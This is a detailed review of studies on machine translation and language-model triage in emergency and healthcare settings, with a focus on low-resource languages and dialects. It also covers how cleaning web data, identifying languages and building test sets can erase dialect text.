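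*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on instructions written for individual patients. At least 90 per cent of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but fewer were in Russian. A single wrong sentence can make an instruction sheet unsafe. If one sentence in ten were wrong and errors fell at random, about 65 per cent of ten-sentence sheets would contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, which lowers that figure, and many are harmless, so sentence-level accuracy is a poor guide to how many patients go home with a faulty sheet.

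The languages in that test all have plenty of data, and results are worse for languages with less. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues had native speakers judge 20 common discharge phrases in seven languages. Accuracy ranged from 94 per cent in Spanish to 67.5 per cent in Farsi and 55 per cent in Armenian, according to *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*. HealthDay's *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (2024) reports that in a later test of instructions for children, machine translation matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

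Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, tested ChatGPT and Google Translate with a simple method that any hospital with interpreters could copy. The hospital's translators read phrases the systems had translated, without seeing the original English, and had to work out what they meant. Jue reports that both systems produced nonsense and even made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

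A nearly correct translation can also lead people to do the wrong thing. Ayvazyan and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o translate official Australian earthquake advice into Chinese and Spanish, then asked 62 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking translation students what they would do. The English advice is not to use a doorway unless you know it is strong enough to hold up the building. ChatGPT-4o translated "doorway" into Spanish as *puerta*, which usually means the door itself. Only 44 per cent of the Spanish speakers understood that the advice was about sheltering under a door frame, compared with 66 per cent of the Chinese speakers. Other Spanish speakers thought it meant they shouldn't open a door or walk through one.

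Ayvazyan and colleagues selected the passages that looked most problematic, so results for the full text would have been better. But Spanish and Chinese are among the best-resourced languages, and a word-matching score would barely change if a translation confused "door" with "doorway".

As a simple remedy, they then asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in the target language and to revise its translation accordingly. The revised versions were considerably easier to understand and act on. They still recommend that a person check the text, partly to catch errors and partly because somebody has to take responsibility for it.

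### Good enough compared with what?

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports that professional written translation in American hospitals commonly takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. That is too slow for a flood warning. Machine translation makes most sense as a fast first draft, with the saved time spent on checking, but this requires someone on shift who reads the language. Ayvazyan and colleagues cite the US National Weather Service, where Spanish-speaking forecasters used it to cut the work on a hurricane bulletin from an hour to under ten minutes.

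For live conversations, the alternative to machine translation is often better than people assume. American emergency services are supposed to provide qualified human interpreters, in person or by phone, and a translation app may be worse than an interpreter. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which examines translated text messages to 911, notes that news coverage tends to compare machine translation with no language help at all.

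Agencies also tend to judge these tools on very little evidence. Bansal and colleagues mention emergency managers who had one native speaker check Google Translate in one language, then used the result to decide whether it was good enough in every language. The same service had a BLEU score of 56 into Spanish and 4 into Dinka, so that check is almost useless for judging other languages.

Where no system translates a language well enough, an agency without translators can write in a language that more people share. *Translating Under Pressure* suggests simplified English for Italy, where many residents and visitors have limited Italian. In parts of Africa, the shared language could be Swahili, Arabic or French, all of which the systems handle well. People who speak only Dinka or Kanuri would still need someone to translate the warning for them.

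## Do systems judge urgency the same way in every language?

Software often gives a message a different urgency label when only its language or alphabet changes. Few researchers have tested this. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) surveys 46 papers on language software for hospital emergency departments. Only five deal with triage, and 32 use English. The most useful test so far uses real text messages about pregnancy and newborns in India.

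### Classify directly or translate first

When an emergency line receives a message in Odia, a language of eastern India, a multilingual model can label it directly, or a translation system can turn it into English for a classifier to label. Direct classification depends on how much Odia was in the model's training data. The model may misread the message, or read it correctly and still label it differently from the same message in English. Translating first uses the language in which classifiers work best, but the label can be no better than the translation. If the translation omits the word "trapped", the classifier receives a calm English sentence with no sign that anything is missing.

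For *Detecting Urgency Status of Crisis Tweets*, Sarioglu Kayi, Nan and colleagues (2020) paid workers to label 1,919 English tweets on a four-step urgency scale. The workers labelled a tweet about a sick uncle trapped in Kathmandu "extremely urgent" and one offering prayers "not urgent". The team trained classifiers on these tweets, using language models that represent sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers, whatever the language. The classifiers could then label Sinhala and Odia without having seen a labelled example in either.

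The usual score for urgency classification is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "urgent" labels that are right) with recall R (the share of urgent messages that the system catches) as 2PR / (P + R). Testers often average the F1 of each label, which can hide missed emergencies. If ten of 100 messages are urgent, and a system catches six of them and makes no other mistakes, its average F1 is about 96 out of 100 when each label is weighted by its number of messages, even though the system missed four of the ten urgent messages. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends reporting recall on urgent cases separately, since a missed emergency can do more harm than a false alarm.

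Sarioglu Kayi's team gave the urgent and non-urgent labels equal weight in scoring, so random guessing would score 50. Their system scored 76.5 in English, 63.5 in Sinhala and 62.6 in Odia. Only about 14 of the 181 Sinhala test sentences were urgent, so a single urgent sentence could change the recall by seven points.

*Cross-lingual Classification of Crisis-related Tweets Using Machine Translation* (Al Amer, Lee and Smith, 2023) compares the two routes and a third, translating the training data. It classifies tweets by type of disaster (storm, epidemic or neither) rather than by urgency. The Arabic test tweets came from Alharbi and Lee's Kawarith collection.

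| Method | Accuracy on Arabic tweets |
|---|---|
| Train on Arabic tweets | 91% |
| Train on English tweets, classify the Arabic directly | 55% |
| Train on English tweets, translate the Arabic into English | 62% |
| Translate the English training tweets into Arabic | 70% |

The Arabic word for "floods" is spelled like the name of the South Korean capital, and the translation system often mistranslated it as "Seoul". But bad translation was only part of the problem, since accuracy rose by just five points when a person translated 500 of the tweets. The English and Arabic tweets also came from different disasters, and different teams had labelled them. Translating the training data scored higher, and developers can also do it before a crisis, when there is time to check the result.

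### Hindi in Latin letters

Many people in India type their own language in Latin letters, much as some Lebanese people write Arabizi. This romanised writing has no agreed spelling and often contains English words. One parent wrote "Baby ko goindice, Hogya", meaning that the baby had jaundice.

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, tested how language models handle such messages. They drew 3,156 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations in which medical staff at an unnamed Indian maternal-health organisation answered questions. Of these messages, 1,791 were romanised and 1,042 were in the language's own script. Nine models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The researchers gave the models a list of danger signs and told them to choose "emergency" when in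 doubt.

All nine models did worse on romanised messages than on native script or English, and the average gap to native script was 5 to 12 F1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 85 to 82 in Hindi but from 79 to 61 in Marathi. Sarvam, a model made for Indian languages, also did worse on romanised messages. The companies have since released stronger models.

GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 labelled the messages in the first version by voting on each one after seeing the medical worker's reply. All three were also among the models tested, so the labels may have favoured them. A later version uses human labels. Two people who labelled the same 200 messages agreed about as often on the romanised ones (87 per cent) as on those in native script (88 per cent).

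The table gives GPT-4o's results in the later version, when it classified each message directly.

| Language | F1, native script | F1, romanised | Emergencies caught, native script | Emergencies caught, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83 | 80 | 75% | 70% |
| Punjabi | 87 | 78 | 80% | 67% |
| Nepali | 81 | 72 | 75% | 66% |
| Telugu | 82 | 73 | 65% | 58% |
| Kannada | 78 | 75 | 50% | 61% |
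| Marathi | 69 | 65 | 39% | 52% |
| All messages | 79 | 76 | 61% | 64% |

The bottom row understates the script gap because about 40 per cent of the romanised messages are in Hindi, which the model handles well. Within each language, the gap averages about six points. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o missed more than a third of the emergencies in either script. In Kannada and Marathi, it caught more of them in Latin letters than in native script.

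### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at their partner organisation. They multiply the 41 million caregivers and patients the organisation has reached by the 56 per cent of messages that are romanised, which gives about 23 million people, and then by an average penalty of 8.6 per cent.

This is a projection, because the models only labelled past messages and no patient received their answers. It assumes that everyone sends one message and that a language model sorts them all. It also assumes that 56 per cent of messages are romanised, as in the sample, but the team drew the sample to cover every language and the share among all users may differ. The penalty is a gap in scores rather than a count of errors, but the error rates give a similar figure. GPT-4o mislabelled 32 per cent of romanised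 messages and 26 per cent of native-script ones, and Claude mislabelled 29 and 21 per cent. Those gaps would produce about 1.5 and 1.8 million extra errors. Many would be harmless, such as calling a question about diet too vague.

### Misreading and misjudging

In their first version, Khullar and colleagues concluded that models often understand a romanised message but still choose the wrong label. In the later version, they tested this by having GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind each wrong label and decide whether the model had understood the main point of the message. GPT-5.1's decisions matched those of human readers about 86 per cent of the time.

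| Language | Wrong labels on romanised messages | Share in which the model had misread the message |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 234 | 27% |
| Punjabi | 73 | 53% |
| Marathi | 62 | 61% |
| Nepali | 32 | 66% |
| Telugu | 153 | 74% |
| Kannada | 103 | 81% |

Across all six languages, misreading accounts for about 55 per cent of the errors, so the original conclusion holds mainly for Hindi. Khullar and colleagues give the example of a woman seven months pregnant who could no longer feel her baby move. The model misread the message as being about a seven-month-old baby.

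Some of the gap remains even when the model reads the message correctly. The team put the same health questions into English, native script and romanised form, and kept 1,527 pairs that the model had understood in both scripts. It scored 74.7 in English, 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in romanised form. Romanised scores were 11 points lower in Kannada and 9 in Marathi, but no lower in Punjabi. One patient had a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. The model labelled the question an emergency in native-script Hindi. In romanised Hindi, it listed the same symptoms in its reasoning and called them red flags, but labelled the question only "conditionally" an emergency.

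### A second look at the uncertain messages

As a possible remedy, Khullar and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to rewrite each message in clean native script before labelling it, and to reason step by step. With GPT-4o, the prompt raised the F1 score on romanised messages but lowered the share of emergencies caught from 64 to 52 per cent. The test cannot show whether the rewriting or the reasoning caused the drop, because the prompt introduced both at once.

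They then rewrote only the uncertain messages. The model first labelled every message directly, and they kept its "emergency" and "not an emergency" labels. The messages it labelled too vague went to the second prompt. These made up 24 per cent of all messages with GPT-4o and 16 per cent with Qwen3.

| Method, on romanised messages | GPT-4o: F1 | GPT-4o: emergencies caught | Qwen3: F1 | Qwen3: emergencies caught |
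|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify directly | 76 | 64% | 71 | 64% |
| Rewrite every message | 78 | 52% | 77 | 65% |
| Rewrite only the vague ones | 83 | 69% | 76 | 72% |

With selective rewriting, both models caught more emergencies, and neither caught fewer in any language. The method is inexpensive, but GPT-4o still missed 31 per cent of emergencies in romanised text and 58 per cent of those in native-script Marathi. Khullar and colleagues designed the method after studying the models' errors on these messages, so it may help less on new ones. A service with enough staff could send the vague messages to a person instead of rewriting them.

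### One gas leak, five labels

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested many more languages with a much smaller model. They wrote 100 short English scenarios about natural disasters and similar emergencies and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then rated each scenario on a six-step scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical", with instructions in the same language as the scenario.

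In 16 of the 30 languages, the model failed to give a valid label to at least 80 per cent of the scenarios. It refused, invented text, or answered with a word not on the scale. The table shows four scenarios from the languages where it answered and some where it struggled.

| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
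| Tornado in a city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Strong winds, minor damage possible | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No label |

Ticona and Anastasopoulos picked these extreme cases because their labels varied the most. The translations suggest a mix of translation errors and labelling errors. In Chinese, the gas leak reads more like a leak of the atmosphere. The Marathi and Amharic versions of the wind scenario stop after the first sentence and leave out the request for help. But the Marathi version of the gas leak is accurate and contains the word for "urgently", and the Spanish version of the tornado mentions widespread destruction, so in these two cases the model mislabelled an adequate translation.

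Llama 3.2 officially supports Spanish but not Marathi or Amharic, and it's very small by current standards. It also did poorly in English, rating none of the 100 scenarios below Medium, while the people in the same experiment seem to have rated 65 of them Low or lower. The experiment is good evidence against using a model this small for triage, but weak evidence about larger models.

### Do people agree across languages?

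Ticona and Anastasopoulos also conclude that people, unlike the model, judge urgency consistently across languages. They base this on eight graduate students, two each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, none of them a professional crisis responder. Each student rated half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. Different people therefore rated the two versions of each scenario, so a difference in labels could come from the person as easily as from the language.

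The published figures do not support the conclusion. The June 2026 version of the paper has two grids that show how labels changed between English and translation, one for people and one for the model, and the two appear to be swapped. The text reports that 48.5 per cent of the model's Medium labels stayed the same, compared with 66.7 per cent for people, but the first number is in the people's grid and the second is in the model's.

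If the grids are swapped, the percentages can be converted back into counts, which show that people gave the English and translated versions the same label for only 17 of the 100 scenarios. Pairing the labels at random would produce about 22 matches. Yet the totals for each label are almost identical, with 33 scenarios rated Low in English and 36 in translation, and seven rated Critical in English and six in translation. This would be expected if the analysis had matched scenarios with the wrong translations. Whatever the cause, the data cannot show whether people agree across languages. The model kept its English label for 37 of the 100 scenarios, but that number compares English with an average over 13 languages, which hides most of the variation.

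### Newer and larger systems

A model can rate an illness as about equally serious in two languages and still give different advice. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model's severity scores averaged between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language. It advised going to the emergency room in 30 per cent of runs in English and Arabic, 20 per cent in Chinese, 13 per cent in Spanish and none in Hindi or Japanese.

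Wong proposes that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and follows that country's habits, such as seeing a clinic first in Japan. Stating the location changed the advice. The emergency-room rate fell from 30 per cent to zero when the English prompt placed the patient in Mumbai, and rose from zero to 73 per cent when the Hindi prompt placed the patient in the United States. Translating the Japanese prompt into English raised the rate to 37 per cent, close to the English result, so translating first also removes the clue to the patient's country.

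An emergency service can put its location in the prompt, but this doesn't remove the effect of language. When every prompt placed the patient in the United States, the rate was still 40 per cent in English, 47 per cent in Japanese and 97 per cent in Chinese. Wong tested one model on one set of symptoms, only in languages with plenty of data, and did not ask doctors which advice was right.

Systems built for triage can narrow the gap. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot for WhatsApp users in India that works in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot searches its medical guidelines in the user's own language but compares symptoms with its danger signs in English. Fixed rules also flag explicit signs of a crisis. If none of these checks raises an alert, the system checks again after drafting a reply. This later check produced most of the alerts in the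 test (160 of 263).

Jha and colleagues tested the system on 150 messages in each language, of which 90 needed care the same day or immediately. It caught 91 per cent of these in English, 89 per cent in Hindi and 86 per cent in Assamese, and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the harmless messages. The five-message gap between English and Assamese could be chance. Of the cases that needed immediate care, the system missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. The test messages came from patient profiles that experts had written, so they may be easier to read than messages from frightened parents.

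## How is scarce data cleaned without losing the dialect?

Raw data contains spam, duplicates, wrong labels and private details, so developers clean it before they train a model. Cleaning is riskier for a dialect than for a standard language, because a filter tuned on the standard form can easily treat the dialect's unusual words, inconsistent spelling and phrases from neighbouring languages as errors.

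The Ghanaian corpus from Gyamfi and colleagues is an example. They started with 90,000 candidate sentences and kept 41,513. They removed 5,000 Ewe sentences for mixing dialects, 7,499 Fante and 7,348 Ga sentences for mixing languages, and 3,000 Ga sentences for urban slang. Those four groups make up 47 per cent of everything they rejected. (They give a rejection rate of 32 per cent, but their own counts come to 54.)

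A pilot system trained on the filtered data had a BLEU score 15 per cent higher than one trained on the unfiltered data. But if the test sentences had passed the same filters, the gain is weak evidence of how well the system would handle real speech. Ga speakers in cities often mix in English and Akan, and someone reporting a fire in Accra is unlikely to separate the languages.

### Language identification

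The usual first step is to identify the language of each text. The fastest tools look at short letter sequences and choose the language in which those sequences are most typical. They are very accurate on test sets that have a similar number of sentences in every language, but that accuracy may not carry over to the web, where almost all text is in languages other than the one being collected.

Suppose a crawl, a mass download of web pages, holds one billion sentences, of which 10,000 are in the dialect. A filter that finds 99 per cent of them keeps 9,900. If it also wrongly keeps 1 in 10,000 of the other sentences, that adds about 100,000, so only about 9 per cent of the sentences it keeps are in the dialect.

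*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for the dialect's share of the filtered text, xr / (xr + (1 − x)f), where x is the dialect's share of the crawl, r is the share of dialect sentences that the filter finds, and f is the share of other sentences that it wrongly admits. With x and r fixed as above, the dialect's share of the filtered text depends only on f.

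| Other sentences wrongly admitted | Wrong sentences in the result | Share of the result in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

Caswell and colleagues' language identification models had average F1 scores above 90 on as many as 1,629 languages. But when people checked the text that such models had collected from the web, they found that for many of the smaller languages only about 5 per cent was in the right language. Half of the Oromo corpus was English text containing the word "essay" at least three times, because letter sequences such as "essa" are very common in Oromo.

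Newer tools are better, but the text they collect for a small language can still be mostly in other languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight widely used tools. GlotLID, which has the widest coverage, wrongly admitted 6 sentences in 100,000 on average across 1,351 languages. At that rate, 14 per cent of the text kept in the example would be in the dialect.

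An average score across many languages also hides the hardest cases, which are closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the sentence *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. When Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested *OpenLID-v3* on parliamentary speeches from the Balkans, it labelled 22 per cent of the Croatian and Serbian sentences as Bosnian. Dialects usually have the same problem as Bosnian, because most of the text wrongly labelled as the dialect comes from a much larger related language.

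Some developers deal with confusion between similar dialects by merging their labels. Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into a single Arabic label, and Iranian Persian and Dari into a single Farsi label. The merged labels are more reliable, but an aid group that needs Dari text for Afghanistan now has to find it some other way. Leaving out a label can also cause text to be mislabeled. The previous version of the system had no label for Serbian in Latin letters, and half of the "Bosnian" text in one large collection turned out to be Serbian.

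Another approach is to keep a text only if two tools agree on its language. Fedorova and colleagues combined their tool with GlotLID, and the combination had the fewest false positives on all three of their general tests. On the parliamentary speeches, however, it found only 29 per cent of the Serbian sentences written in Latin script, compared with 54 per cent for their tool alone. On posts by Twitter users from the region, it found nothing because the two tools never agreed.

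Word lists have the best-measured benefit. Caswell and colleagues compiled lists of words that help to tell about 500 languages apart and also trained a larger, slower identification model. Together, the lists and the model raised the median share of correct text from 5.5 to 71.2 per cent. Filtering by word list also drops genuine sentences that contain no listed word. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used word lists for the roughly one third of its languages with the most contamination. The lists were too strict for some varieties, such as English-based pidgins, so the team put back pages whose web address pointed to the language.

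Filters also discard text when the tool's confidence is low. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected at different cut-offs, and the best cut-off was above 0.8 for Arabic and about 0.3 for Swahili. They then set each language's cut-off one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. This is better than a single cut-off for every language, but it could still remove dialect text. A message halfway between standard and dialect Arabic may get a middling score for both, and a cut-off of 0.8 would discard it.

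### Audits of web text

Until about 2020, few people had checked what these filters let through. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, asked 51 volunteers to read samples of about 100 lines each from 205 single-language sets in five public collections. In 87 of the sets, less than half of the text was usable, and in 15 none of it was. One set labelled as Zambian Sign Language consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves.

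Overall averages had hidden the problem. In mC4, one of the five collections, 93 per cent of sentences were correct when each sentence counted equally, but only 72 per cent when each language counted equally, because the large languages were nearly clean and supplied most of the sentences.

Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean one text collection with a stronger language filter. The share of correct text rose from 8 to 80 per cent in Lingala and from 2 to 33 per cent in Oromo. But the filter also removed about half of the genuine sentences in both languages, and each set shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 or fewer, probably too few to build anything with.

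They also found that translation scores across 21 languages had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with dataset size and 0.73 with the estimated number of correct sentences. This is only a correlation across a few languages, but it suggests that a filter should be judged by how much good text it leaves as well as by how much bad text it removes.

Auditing 100 lines this way took between two minutes and two hours, and volunteers who did not speak the language agreed with speakers about 79 per cent of the time on whether a sentence pair was usable. They could not have judged dialect, though, and had no label for a sentence in the right language but the wrong dialect. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend adding one.

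*FineWeb2*, a collection of five billion documents filtered with separate settings for each language, shows what later filters can do. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on its text in 14 languages and compared them with models trained on earlier multilingual collections. The *FineWeb2* models did best in 11 of the 14, although models trained on collections that specialists had made for a single language sometimes did better. All 14 are large languages, such as Arabic, Swahili and Japanese, and none of the tests covered dialects.

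For languages with the least data, the text is clean but covers few subjects. In 70 per cent of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained only on these documents handles the language of scripture much better than that of a flood warning.

### Duplicates

Web text is full of duplicates because people share the same posts and websites copy each other's articles. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash to group texts that share most of their five-word sequences, then kept one text from each group. Models trained on the deduplicated text generally did better, although the gain varied a lot between languages.

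Near-duplicate removal can delete regional versions of the same text. Suppose a local office adapts a 100-word flood bulletin by replacing three separate words with regional ones. The two versions share 81 of their 111 distinct five-word runs. With the settings used for *FineWeb2*, MinHash would group them as duplicates about 70 per cent of the time. If the standard version is kept, the dataset loses the regional words in the other.

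Penedo and colleagues also recorded how many copies each text had. They later repeated some texts up to ten times in training, which improved most of the models. Texts with no copies, and those with the most, tended to be of lower quality. A dialect project could store near-duplicates in groups instead of deleting them. Nobody seems to have measured whether that helps, but storage costs very little for a small language.

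### Sentence pairs

A parallel corpus can pair correct sentences that don't match. Kreutzer and colleagues found that about two thirds of the pairs they read in WikiMatrix, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, were not translations of each other. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and the Dutch one names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A model trained on such pairs may replace one name or place with another.

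The usual automatic check compares the length of each translation with the length of its source. Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025), in *The African Languages Lab*, describe a collection of text and speech in 40 African languages. They divided the translation's length by the source's and removed sentence pairs with an unusual ratio. A normal ratio for one pair of languages can be unusual for another, so they worked out what counts as unusual separately for each language pair, from a sample of 10,000 sentence pairs.

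A length check catches a translation that stops halfway, but it would accept the sentences about the two prime ministers, which are 45 and 49 characters long. It can also remove a good translation that explains a term the language has no word for. After training on the collection, a small model scored 15 BLEU points higher on average across 31 languages. Wang and colleagues did not report a separate result for the length check, so this gain shows only the value of the data as a whole.

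On the same project's collection platform, a translation counts as verified if more than five users approve it and fewer than three reject it. This involves people who know the language in checking, but if most of them speak the main dialect, they can vote down a correct translation in a smaller dialect.

### Machine-translated text

Machine-translated text now contaminates training data, since a model trained on it learns the translation system's mistakes. The text is also likely to lose dialect, because translation systems mostly produce the standard form. Kreutzer and colleagues did not measure how much of the text in their audit was machine-generated, and they named this as an important gap.

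Machine translation can be hard to tell from poor human translation. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, suspected that much of the Hausa text in a well-known test set was machine-translated. They ran the English sentences through Google Translate and compared the output with the Hausa text. Few sentences matched exactly, but the two versions shared several wrong word choices. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Google Translate had probably changed since the translators did their work, and a human translator can make the same literal mistakes as a machine.

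Wikipedia is a particular concern because many tools use it as a sample of clean text. Penedo and colleagues used it to build automatic lists of common words for recognising real text in each language, but for some languages it contained so much English that English words filled the lists. Caswell and colleagues found that the Wikipedia text for some languages contained many template-generated pages, especially census entries. Machine-translated articles in a small Wikipedia would spread the same way, first into the word lists and language identification tools, then into every collection that relies on them. Asking a few speakers to read a sample is probably the best protection.

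### Spelling

Spelling normalisation replaces a word's different spellings with one form, which gives a model more examples of each word. It can also erase differences that matter. In Ewe, *tó* means "mountain" and *tō* means "buffalo", so a program that strips tone marks makes their spellings identical. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the Hausa letters ɓ and ɗ had often become plain b and d.

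Software that tidies up spaces and symbols can easily delete invisible characters that affect spelling. South Azerbaijani, which uses the Arabic script, has one that shows whether a letter stands for a vowel or for *h*. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) report in *Languages Still Left Behind* that a native speaker found spelling errors in 29 of 50 test sentences, and that this character was a consistent problem.

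The safest practice is to store the original spelling beside the normalised one, so that later users can undo the change. Khaled and colleagues store the raw output of every system before normalising it for scoring, so anyone with the files can rescore it under different rules. Rashid's project covers 42 varieties in Bangladesh, many of them unwritten, and keeps a phonetic transcription together with the audio. These choices are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they require few resources, and a deleted spelling is hard to recover.

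Written transcription rules specify in advance whether to write what people said or its equivalent in the standard language, how to write numbers and what to do with foreign words. Under Khaled and colleagues' rules for Arabic, transcribers spell out numbers and keep English words in Latin letters.

Conventions for writing numbers and English words can affect comparisons between speech recognition systems. Sada-ASR's lead over Microsoft's system, which writes numbers as digits, shrinks from 1.83 points to 0.74 on clips without numbers or English words. A project with no written transcription rules may have similar differences between its transcribers without noticing.

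### Personal details

Removing names, addresses and health details protects callers but also discards some of what emergency software most needs to learn, such as how people say the names of streets and villages. Replacing a name with an invented one of the same kind does less damage than deleting it, though a model trained on invented street names will not learn the real ones from them.

Automatic removal of personal details is likely to be less accurate in a dialect. A tool trained on the standard form may miss a local nickname and leave a person identifiable, or mistake a dialect word for a name and delete it. A speaker of the dialect therefore has to check the result, under the same confidentiality rules as the call-takers.

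Consent makes some of this easier. Contributors to the African collection agree to the use of their recordings and translations and can withdraw later, and Wang and colleagues encrypt what they store. People who phone an ambulance have not given such consent. Web text is an intermediate case. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain personal information, and rely on general quality filters and an offer to address concerns.

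### Annotators and labels

The quality of decisions about dialect depends on the people who make them. Khaled and colleagues employ more than 100 annotators from across the Arab world, with reviewers and specialists for difficult cases. They put the same test recordings in every annotator's queue and add hidden duplicates to see whether different people transcribe the same audio in the same way. Rashid's project trained its field team in phonetic transcription, piloted the whole procedure for a day with one community, and then had 43 validators check recordings from 77 speakers.

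Projects should report how often annotators agree, but a single figure can be misleading. In *CommonLID*, native speakers labelled lines of web text by language, and only 3.2 per cent of the lines with more than one annotator got conflicting labels. Of the 2,043 lines with exactly two labels, 1,218 had labels for two kinds of Arabic. Agreement was therefore high overall but much weaker on which dialect a line was in. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept both labels where they could not settle on one, which is sensible because many sentences belong to both varieties.

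High agreement can also result from filtering. Gyamfi and colleagues report 98.4 per cent agreement, but their rules had already excluded much of the mixed and informal language that people tend to disagree about. *CommonLID* used existing language identification tools to select text for annotators to check, so the annotators rarely saw text in a variety that no tool recognised.

Labels for region, age and recording conditions let later users choose the data they need and test each group separately. Gyamfi and colleagues tagged their Twi sentences as 60 per cent Asante, 30 per cent Akuapem and 10 per cent Bono, so a developer can see at once that Bono is thin. A label for background noise is often better than deletion, since emergency calls are noisy too. (Some recordings are beyond saving. In the Kusaal part of the project, 40 per cent of the first recordings were unusable.)

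Detailed labels can conflict with privacy. Rashid's corpus averages fewer than two speakers per variety, and one of its languages, Rengmitcha, has only about six speakers left. Publishing a speaker's age and district would identify them to anyone in the community. For varieties this small, it makes sense to publish broad categories and restrict access to the details.

### Training and test data

The last step is to split the data into training and test sets. A random split is simple but overstates how well the system performs, because pieces of the same recording, event or text end up in both sets.

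The test set should contain only speakers and events that are not in the training data. A model that has learned a speaker's voice and microphone will transcribe that speaker more accurately than a new one. Messages about one flood repeat the same river, streets and hashtags, so a classifier can score well by recognising them without learning what makes a message urgent. Near-duplicates, such as two retweets with different endings, have to go together in either the training set or the test set.

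Language identification tests give a rough idea of how much a score can be inflated when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Franc, one of the tools that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared, was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its F1 score was 96 on text from the declaration and 61 on web text labelled by native speakers. GlotLID, which relies on the Bible for training data in many small languages, scored 93 on the Bible and 69 on web text. The tests cover different languages and the web text is harder, so overlap with the training data does not explain the whole gap. Models may also have trained on the public TICO-19 translations, which would inflate their scores on that text.

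Related clips also make a result less certain than the same number of independent clips would. Khaled and colleagues cut their 53,597 test clips from 14,686 recordings. Clips from one recording have the same speaker and sound quality, so they aren't independent evidence. Khaled and colleagues therefore resampled whole recordings to calculate their margins of error. For a dialect test with only a few speakers, this gives a wider and more realistic margin.

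### Errors in the test itself

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if the test answers are wrong. FLORES, the standard translation test for small languages, has about 3,000 English sentences that professionals translated into more than 200 languages, with a quality threshold of 90 per cent. Abdulmumin and colleagues had native speakers review its two public parts in four African languages.

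| Language | Corrected in the development part (997 sentences) | Corrected in the test part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63%) | 70 (7%) |
| Zulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) |
| Xitsonga | not reviewed | 83 (8%) |

Some corrections were minor, but others changed the meaning. Before correction, one Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth implied that the baby was also the patient having the operation. The old versions of the corrected sentences had BLEU scores of only 57 to 76 against the new ones, so a system that translated these sentences perfectly would have lost roughly a quarter to two fifths of its score when tested against the old versions.

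The corrections also moved the text towards the formal standard. Reviewers replaced borrowed words, such as the Northern Sotho *pabamente* ("pavement"), with native ones, and they counted the Xitsonga *dokodela* as an error for "Dr". This is reasonable for an encyclopaedia, but people in an emergency may well use the borrowed word, so a test for emergency software should accept both.

FLORES has been even less reliable for dialects. Abdulmumin and colleagues list user complaints that the Moroccan, Mesopotamian, Najdi and Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic versions were almost identical to Standard Arabic. A system could therefore score well on the Moroccan version without producing Moroccan Arabic.

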